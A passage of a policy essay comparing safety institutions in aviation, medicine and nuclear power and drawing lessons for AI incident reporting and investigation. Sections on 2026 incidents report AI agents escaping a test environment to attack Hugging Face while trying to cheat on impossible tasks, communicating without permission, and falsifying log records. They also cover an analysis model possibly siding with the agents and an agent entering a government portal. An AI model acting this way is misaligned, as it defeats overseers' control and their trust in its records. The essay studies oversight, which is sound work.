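It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. A 1982 review found that 97.7% of a sample of 353 reports were relevant to safety, and most readers of the system's publications thought the publications improved safety. But the system's own advisory committee did the review, and neither finding measures how many accidents the system prevented. NASA acknowledges that the reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. They can, however, explain why someone made a mistake,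 which radar tracks and flight recorders rarely do.

### Turning pooled data into fixes

A reporting system can warn people, but someone still has to choose remedies and get rival companies to adopt them. In American aviation, much of this falls to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in the late 1990s. The team set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years.

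Small groups studied one type of accident at a time, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground. They reviewed past cases, listed the points where something could have prevented the crash, and scored possible fixes by how much risk each would remove and how hard it would be to carry out. Members then adopted the best fixes, mostly without waiting for a rule.

Since 2007 the team has also had access to a programme that pools airlines' flight-recorder data with their crews' reports. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data under agreements that stop anyone using it to punish an airline or pilot. If crews at six airlines each get one terrain warning at the same point on the same approach, no single airline is likely to notice a pattern, but an analyst with all six records will.

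The FAA says that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the target. This figure reflects all the changes at American airlines in that decade, including newer aircraft and terrain-warning equipment that the FAA required. Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate considerably. The team probably deserves a good share of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

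Pooled data doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found existing records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other there, 85 of them very close. Fifty years after TWA 514, these warnings still hadn't led to a change in the helicopter route.

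### Why medicine got less from the same idea

In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, signed an agreement with NASA to build a Patient Safety Reporting System closely modeled on aviation's. Staff voluntarily sent reports to NASA, which removed the names and returned the identification strip. The system never received nearly as many reports as aviation's, and it no longer runs.

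The most likely reason is that the department's staff had little to gain from it. The department was expanding its own internal reporting system at the same time. That system was legally confidential, and each hospital used it to investigate the causes of its own mishaps, so a nurse who reported internally could see something change on the ward. Pilots want to report to NASA because doing so protects them from the authority that can suspend their licences. Nurses who wrote to NASA had the same neutral recipient but no comparable protection from an employer, a state licensing board or a patient's lawyer.

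Congress tried a different design in 2005. It allowed hospitals to send safety data to independent bodies called Patient Safety Organizations and removed one obstacle by protecting the data from use in lawsuits. By 2019, according to the health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with one, and nearly all of them found it valuable. Many hospitals will share their failures with outsiders under the right legal terms.

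But lessons were slow to spread beyond each organisation's own members. The national database meant to combine the organisations' data opened only in 2019, 14 years after the law. The legal protection was also weaker than hospitals had hoped. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that patients could still obtain incident records that state law required hospitals to make. And staff often don't report incidents. In 2012 the inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal systems picked up only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

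Charles Billings, who helped found aviation's reporting system, doubted that more reports would solve medicine's problem. He wrote of under-reporting in 1998, "I'm not at all sure that that is the critical problem." Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes him asking how many signals would justify action, given that hospitals already had many. It also quotes the patient-safety specialist Suzette Woodward, who thinks schemes that collect every kind of incident produce so much data that the lessons arrive late and people ignore them.

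The anaesthetists had more success with near misses, using a different method. Cooper's team interviewed people instead of waiting for them to submit forms, which may be the more useful precedent for a small field.

### What AI has in December 2026

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs with volunteers, and a monitor that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, builds automatically from news stories. They are useful for studying publicly visible harms, such as deepfake fraud or a chatbot's dangerous advice, but of little use for studying near misses inside a developer, because those seldom reach the news.

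California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has imposed reporting duties since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
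| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Much the same as California's | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure; the code adds serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
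| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

Most of these triggers apply only after someone has been harmed. The main exception is California's rule on deception, which applies when a model gets around its developer's controls outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This rule covers only grave near misses, and the developer decides whether an event qualifies. It would probably not cover an agent that left its test environment through a badly configured server but deceived nobody and did no damage.

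The reports also go to governments, as United's did in 1974. California must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. This will help legislators, but it would be far too slow to warn a rival developer with the same fault. A yearly summary would probably have come too late for TWA, whose plane crashed six weeks after United's near miss.

Staff at AI companies also have some protected channels. California requires large developers to let employees who work on serious risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and it forbids retaliation against them. The EU's AI Office has an encrypted channel for people who suspect breaches of the AI Act. A nonprofit called the AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders consult independent experts anonymously. All of these channels are for people who think something is wrong and someone should be held accountable, so an engineer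 who left a permission open overnight and found that an agent had used it has no obvious reason to use them.

The AI industry lacks somewhere for people to report ordinary mistakes and surprises. The recipient would need to be neither the employer nor a regulator, be able to question the sender in confidence, and pass the lesson to other developers within days or weeks. As of December 2026, no organisation appears to do all of this. Developers exchange some information about threats and security flaws, but they do so through company representatives, who can choose what to leave out.

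### Can a report stay confidential when there are only a few companies?

A reporter's identity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Tens of thousands of flights take off in the United States every day, so a report of a missed altitude could have come from any of a large number of people. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a few dozen people may know about any particular incident, so the details of a report could reveal who wrote it.

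The American nuclear regulator faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when it considered copying the aviation system after the accident at Three Mile Island. Finlayson and Ims noted that there were only 75 operating plants and that the same people worked in the same control rooms every day. They also noted that the regulator usually penalised the company that ran a plant and rarely the individual operator. Immunity from the regulator would therefore be worth much less to an operator than to a pilot.

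In a second study, *Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System*, Finlayson and Newton interviewed 18 of the regulator's staff and 11 people from four power companies, and showed them a sample report with the sender's details removed. Almost any fact about the incident could identify the sender. Managers thought that with a little detective work they could tell whether a report had come from their own plant, and then make a good guess at who had sent it. A report seemed to be of limited value once an editor had removed everything that might identify someone.

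Finlayson and Newton thought the system could still work if it were changed. It would mainly publish trends, based on reports pooled over at least three months. It would circulate a report of a single incident only if the matter was serious and the regulator hadn't already heard of it through normal channels. They suggested that an organization outside government run the system, since it could control access to the files more tightly. They also suggested lighter penalties for companies whose staff took part. They recommended that the regulator launch the system as soon as possible, but there is no sign that it did.

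Pooling requires many reports, which is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear power. Finlayson and Newton were planning for 5,000 to 7,000 reports a year, but a handful of AI developers might send a few hundred. Finding trends also requires analysts to classify incidents consistently. In a trial, five novice analysts each coded nine invented incidents, and at least four of them agreed on 56% of the entries. The hardest question was which influence had mattered most to what people did, and the five analysts never all agreed on it. With a few hundred reports, errors like these could easily hide any trend, so an AI scheme would have to rely on alerts about single incidents, which pose the greatest risk to confidentiality.

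Reports may be easier to anonymize in AI than in nuclear power, where plants differed so much that technical details identified the plant. AI developers use much of the same open-source software, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and run agents in similar test environments. If an alert explains that an agent can reach the internet through a certain kind of software-download server, every developer knows what to check but learns little about where it happened. This advantage won't apply to incidents that depend on an unreleased model's abilities or a secret training method, which will include some of the most important ones.

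Removing names and details in this way would hide the company from its rivals much better than it would hide the engineer from the company. Colleagues who lived through an incident will recognise it however vague the description. The employer is also the main threat to the engineer, who could lose a job and valuable shares, or face a claim for revealing trade secrets. A regulator's waiver would not help with that, so the developer itself would have to promise in writing not to look for or punish people who report in good faith to the neutral body.

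A developer might agree to this to learn from the others, but the nuclear managers' response suggests it might not. Several dismissed the proposed system as redundant, even though they said their companies' internal programmes had collected far more incidents than they had passed to the regulator, and nobody was sharing those across the industry. AI developers compete harder than those power companies did, and a leaked report could now affect a company's share price.

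The recipient would also need to keep names out of court. NASA could rely on an agreement with the FAA, and the Patient Safety Organizations can rely on a law. A private body has neither, so a judge could order it to hand over its files. Its best substitute is to return or destroy the identifying details as soon as the last question has been answered, as NASA did from the start. That limits what a court could obtain, although a judge could still order an analyst to testify.

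A founder can test much of this before asking any developer to sign anything. Former employees and a few willing teams could describe perhaps twenty past near misses in interviews, as Cooper's anaesthetists did, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. An editor would turn each into a short alert. Security staff at several developers would then read the alerts, guess which company each came from, and say whether they would check anything in their own systems. The scheme needs a different design if they can name the company most of the time or wouldn't check anything. If they start checking things and can't tell where the alerts came from, the founder can show those results to a developer's lawyers.

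## Independent investigation of accidents

An accident investigation body finds out why an accident happened and recommends how to prevent another. It doesn't decide who is liable, and it can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. These limits are useful because people talk more openly to someone who can't punish them, and because a body that doesn't write rules never has to investigate whether its own rules contributed to an accident.

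A regulator can order changes after an accident, but its own rules or inspections may have contributed to it. In court, people who fear losing a case say as little as they can. A company reviewing its own accident knows its systems best, but it chooses which questions to ask and how much to publish. Near-miss reporting depends on people choosing to submit reports, whereas an investigator with legal powers can begin work without being invited.

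### How the NTSB works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It opened in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. Congress moved it out under a 1974 law because it had concluded that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was fully independent of other agencies. The Board now has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and about 400 staff.

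After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records. The Board can subpoena anything it doesn't get voluntarily. It invites the airline, the manufacturers and the unions to join the investigation as "parties", because their engineers and pilots know the aircraft better than the Board's staff do. The FAA has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers can't be parties. Parties help gather the facts and may propose conclusions. The Board's staff analyze the facts, and its members vote on the probable cause.

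A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in an investigation, as Tesla did in 2018 after it published its own account of a fatal crash in California while the Board was still investigating. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned that companies expecting lawsuits have a conflict of interest when they help to establish the facts, and urged the Board to use more outside experts.

Some legal protections make cooperation easier. Litigants cannot use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. The Board may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording but not the audio.

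The Board usually publishes preliminary facts after about a month and a final report after one to two years. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must respond in writing within 90 days and can refuse, but must give reasons.

That freedom to refuse has led to deaths. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The Board identified the weakness in the door's lock and recommended a change. The FAA let the manufacturer deal with the problem voluntarily instead of ordering a fix. In March 1974 the same type of door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

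Still, the Board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations since 1967. That is impressive for a body that can only advise, although a small change to a manual counts as much in this figure as an expensive new device.

### The Washington collision

The collision near Washington in January 2025 showed what the Board can and can't do. About six weeks after the crash, the Board urgently recommended keeping helicopters off the route beside the airport whenever certain runways were in use, and the FAA agreed within days. A year after the crash, the Board published findings on the cause that the FAA would be unlikely to publish about itself. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Board found systemic failures at the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to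 separate them from airliners, and had failed to review its own data and act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters.

But in September 2026 the Board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable. It uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that wouldn't solve the problem, or takes too long. The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chair, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA's head had said in July that the agency could move forward without Congress but would prefer direction from it.

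Congress was slow to act. The House passed one safety bill by 396 votes to 10, but a rival bill that the Senate had passed unanimously fell one vote short in the House. AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that in December lawmakers announced a bill to put such equipment in all military and civilian aircraft that fly in crowded airspace. The Board couldn't order any of this, but it could give the victims' families and members of Congress a precise list of what the FAA hadn't done.

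### A copy without the legal foundations

The US Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do for computer security what the NTSB does for transport. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were federal officials and security experts from companies. Its three reports covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the US government.

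The Microsoft report (2024) is the best evidence that the idea can work. The review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the attackers probably obtained a crucial digital key, then told the board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only months later, after the board repeatedly asked whether it would. Without the board's questions, the error might have stood much longer. Microsoft's president later accepted responsibility for every failing the report identified.

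The review board nevertheless lacked most of what protects the NTSB:

- It rested on an executive order, so the next administration could end it without asking Congress.
- It had no power to subpoena evidence and relied on companies to cooperate.
- A Homeland Security official chaired it, although the department is responsible for much of the government's own cybersecurity.
- Its members had other full-time jobs, some at technology companies, and had to step aside when a case involved a competitor.

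The order that created the review board required it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into the networks of several federal agencies. The board never reviewed that attack. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and that investigation stopped.

A law isn't complete protection either. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice chair. But the NTSB still had its other members, its staff and its legal duties, so its investigations continued.

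### Investigating harm in English hospitals

England's health investigator also started without a law of its own. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in 2017 on the model of Britain's air accident investigation agency, and its first head had previously run that agency. It depended on the health service for administration, couldn't compel witnesses, and couldn't fully promise them confidentiality. Parliament later passed a law replacing it with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023.

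England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) can enter hospitals, take documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it is a crime. With narrow exceptions, it must not share witnesses' statements with their employers, regulators or the courts. It chooses what to investigate, and anyone who receives a recommendation must reply by a set date. It uses individual cases to study problems that many hospitals share. Hospitals still investigate most of their own incidents.

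One of the earlier body's most useful reports, published in 2021, dealt with "never events", mistakes that the health service said hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The investigators found that several types of never event had no strong safeguard, only procedures that busy staff had to remember. A hospital looking at a single mistake could easily miss this. They recommended taking these types off the list of never events until better safeguards existed. The health service took three years to open a consultation on whether to keep the list at all.

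There is no good measure of how much harm these investigations have prevented. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash found that hospitals were receiving too many recommendations from too many bodies, often made with little attention to cost. Dash proposed making HSSIB a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and the government agreed. The move may reduce duplication, but Congress did the opposite with the NTSB, and HSSIB will find it harder to criticise hospital regulation from inside the regulator.

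### Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Hugging Face also investigated. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that outside forensic specialists helped, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

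OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on their test, which included tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

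This was a real outside investigation, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the terms. It chose the investigators and the dates they could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a broad description of the terms. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. In an NTSB investigation, by contrast, an airline can submit its own view of a crash but can't edit the report.

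The scope also excluded the question of why nobody had acted on earlier warnings, which mattered a great deal in the Washington collision. Jackson and Ford (2026) list several such warnings at OpenAI in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. An OpenAI team noticed related behaviour in late May, and another team found more on 27 June. An outage led to a security investigation on 5 July, six days before the attack. The researchers' seven questions were all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The researchers' report therefore covers the agents' actions in detail, but has much less on the company's decisions.

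Investigators who work by invitation will always face pressure to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate. METR depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and two colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They openly write that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

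Outsiders learned even less about why an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it entered the portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The prime minister said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia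 launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists five other government bodies that took part, including Services Australia itself. On 10 November the government accepted and published all 18 recommendations, but it released the report later. PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recounts the incident but mainly examines whether the government was ready, covering reporting duties, criminal law and coordination between agencies. No outside body appears to have published an explanation of why the agent broke in, or why OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find out and another four to tell anyone in Australia.

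Politicians have also questioned OpenAI. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can make executives answer in public, but they seldom have the staff to check technical answers against large volumes of records.

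### Plans for a public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their argument that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate a case like Hugging Face. The investigator they propose could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in groups such as METR. To protect developers, it could open a case only after a defined trigger, would have to limit its investigation to the incident, and would keep some information confidential. The proposal includes most of what the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. Its weakness is that Congress would have to pass it, and in the autumn one party's objection was enough to block Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to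 keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Australia is closer to acting, but what it plans is a regulator. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. Developers of the most sophisticated models would have to

- keep security controls in place,
- manage serious risks,
- submit models to independent evaluation,
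- report significant incidents quickly,
- publish their safety frameworks, and
- update their practices as standards change.

The regulator could penalise companies that fail to comply, but the government has not decided what the penalties will be or exactly which companies the rules will cover. The government is also considering a new criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

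These powers might make developers more careful, but could also make accidents harder to understand. An engineer whose employer faces prosecution has good reason to keep quiet. If a model causes harm after passing the required evaluation, the regulator will have to judge whether its own requirements were adequate. Parliament could avoid both problems by giving investigations to a separate body with protected interviews, as Britain did for hospitals in 2022. Including this body in the original law would be easier than adding it later.

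### What an outside investigator would need

The Hugging Face investigation is the best available evidence of what outside investigators need, because Wijk and colleagues recorded what they had and lacked. Jackson and Ford add the detail about the missing model.

| Need | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Slightly under a tenth of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board, and the records of later intrusions into OpenAI's systems |
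| Model access | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | The unreleased model that made up the other 95% |
| Legal power | OpenAI's consent | Any way to insist on evidence or a wider scope |
| Staff | Three people with six days on site, and about $400,000 of free computing | Time to read most of the records themselves |

Logs come first because the other evidence is hard to interpret without them. The researchers received a much fuller set of logs on their last visit, and Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly". If they had stopped after the first two days, as originally planned, they would have published a different account.

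Agents can also tamper with the evidence, whereas a crashed aircraft doesn't alter its own flight recorder. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the examples the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. In October METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already called for developers to keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and to give them to investigators on request.

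Logs record what an agent did, but investigators may need access to the model to find out why. They could rerun the same model with one thing changed, such as giving it a task it can complete, and see whether it still tries to cheat. METR has asked for this kind of access, and for information about training, so that investigators can find root causes. Developers will worry about revealing secrets, but outsiders can do the work on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI.

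Because they were short of staff, the researchers had to rely on AI for most of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and siding uncritically with the agents, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A founder can build a better-prepared investigator without anyone's permission. It would have its own tools ready, use models from more than one developer, and have enough people to check the results.

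No founder can create the legal power, but a contract signed before an accident could replace some of it. The developer would agree in advance which events trigger an investigation and which records it must preserve. The investigator would set the scope, including management decisions, and a neutral lawyer would rule on disputed redactions. The developer would also promise to answer every recommendation publicly within 90 days. Philanthropists could pay the investigator, so that its income didn't depend on developers inviting it again. A developer might still refuse to cooperate when it expected the most damaging findings, but it would have to break a public promise to do so, whereas without a contract it could quietly avoid inviting an investigator.

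OpenAI has already accepted a weaker version of this arrangement, so other developers may be willing to discuss it. A founder could start with a rehearsal in which one developer picks an old, minor incident and hands over the records it still has. If the logs are gone or nobody can run the model any more, both sides will find out before a serious accident.

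## Industry bodies that inspect their own members

In peer inspection, experts from other companies in the same industry examine how one company operates. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants this way on ordinary working days, to find weaknesses before they cause an accident. A reactor operator from Georgia who watches a night shift in Illinois can usually tell whether the crew follows its procedures every night or only when visitors come.

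A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and pays for to set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. It may borrow inspectors from its members or employ its own. A trade association promotes its members' interests, mostly by lobbying. A standards writer publishes specifications and leaves the checking to others. AI is getting a standards writer called Appia. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. Somebody else will have to employ the inspectors and decide what happens to a company that fails.

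### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a warning, but nobody passed it on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The airlines had also failed to pass on a warning before TWA 514 crashed.

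A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Many of the early staff also came from the nuclear navy, where strict inspection was normal. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, although membership is voluntary.

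INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The team has around twenty people, some from INPO's staff and some on loan from other companies' plants. They study the plant's records first and then spend about two weeks on site, where they watch maintenance jobs, sit in the control room, test crews in a simulator and compare notes each evening. They then present their findings to the company's chief executive in person. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the plant has to explain how it will fix each problem.

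INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it does show them to the industry's chief executives, who are likely to care most about each other's opinion. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the standard study of INPO, describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how every plant had scored, by name, with the heads of the badly rated companies in the room.

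INPO voluntarily gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on condition that they stayed private. A campaign group sued to see them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Plant managers can therefore be frank with INPO's inspectors, but people who live near a plant can't find out how it scored.

### Why the operators put up with it

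Rees's explanation, which gives his book its title, is that the power companies were hostages to each other's behaviour. After Three Mile Island, they saw that a single careless operator could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, still makes this case to new companies. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan supports it. Camacho recalls that the accident helped halt an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it.

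Congress had also made the companies share liability for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge, which makes a pool of about $16 billion. This shared liability probably gives companies more reason to inspect one another now than it did in 1979, when the most a company could owe was $5 million per reactor. Fear of the public and the regulator must have been the main motive then.

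Insurance for the plants themselves gives operators a more regular incentive to do well in inspections. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A company with a poor rating therefore pays more for insurance every year, even if it never has an accident.

Safety also paid for itself in a way the founders may not have expected, because most things that make a reactor dangerous also make it unreliable. Place puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

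Finally, the operators had little to lose by helping one another. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, and states controlled their prices, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from a plant in Texas.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

Pressure from peers was not enough to fix the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements that never lasted. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

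INPO had judged the plant correctly for years but had failed to get it to change. After the shutdown, INPO became far more forceful. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company's leaders a scathing letter that rejected their recovery plan and blamed the problems on the way they ran the company. Within weeks the company's chairman announced early retirement and its president resigned. The plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

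Rees takes this as evidence that INPO depends on the regulator, and the order of events supports that reading. The peers could identify the problem and eventually embarrass the people responsible, but the plant kept running until the regulator used its legal power to stop it. INPO in turn told the industry things about the company's management that the NRC was less well placed to say, because the NRC mostly checks compliance with rules.

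American reactors have run more safely since 1980, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. In 1980 the average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s the figure was below one, and no American plant has melted down since Three Mile Island. Over the same period, however, the NRC tightened its own rules and operators gained experience. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, gives INPO much of the credit and told Camacho that its inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Still, INPO and the NRC both missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

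### Newcomers and foreign operators

In 2026 INPO is having trouble recruiting the start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine companies are in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July. Camacho found in April that only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

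Some of this is reasonable, because INPO developed its methods on large conventional plants, and several of these companies have only designs on paper. But the start-ups also have weaker reasons to cooperate. The Price-Anderson pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, and many of the start-ups' reactors will be far smaller, so neither the start-ups nor the established companies would have to pay for an accident at the other's plants. The start-ups also haven't yet seen INPO make a plant more reliable. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho that businesses question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profits.

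TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, has joined the supplier programme along with ten other companies, including long-established firms such as Westinghouse. TerraPower's first plant is designed to produce about 345 megawatts, which puts it among the reactors that share liability. INPO also has confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, so the gap may close as new plants are built and their owners need insurance.

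The NRC's plan to inspect less is more worrying. Nieh has defended the cuts partly by saying that the industry's own safety culture is strong. The NRC already relies on INPO to oversee the training of plant staff. But Peach Bottom suggests that the industry polices itself well partly because the NRC is watching, so cutting inspections because self-policing works could make it less effective.

Operators abroad copied INPO after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, includes practically every company that runs a commercial reactor and, like INPO, sends teams of peers into plants. It works without a common regulator or a shared insurance pool, and national regulators vary greatly in strength. Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, was a member, but WANO's reviewers at the time concentrated on how people ran a plant and much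 less on whether its design could survive a tsunami. After the Fukushima accident, the members widened the reviews and agreed to have one at least every four years.

### The chemical and oil industries tried something weaker

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared harsh new laws, and in 1988 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to promise to follow codes covering areas such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years they reported on their own progress, nobody from outside checked their reports, and the association expelled no one for failing to comply.

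In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than companies that had stayed out.

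This doesn't show that membership made companies worse, because the companies chose whether to join. But the dirtiest plants should have had the easiest improvements to make, so the result still reflects poorly on the programme. Some companies probably joined for the reputation and did little to improve.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined the programme over a longer period in two studies published in 2013. One found that it raised members' pollution by about 16%, and the other found that it cut accidents at their plants by roughly two-thirds. If both are right, the difference fits Rees's argument well, because another Bhopal would have hurt every chemical company, while few people outside a town would have noticed slightly higher emissions from the local plant. The association later required outside certification, which suggests that it no longer considered promises enough.

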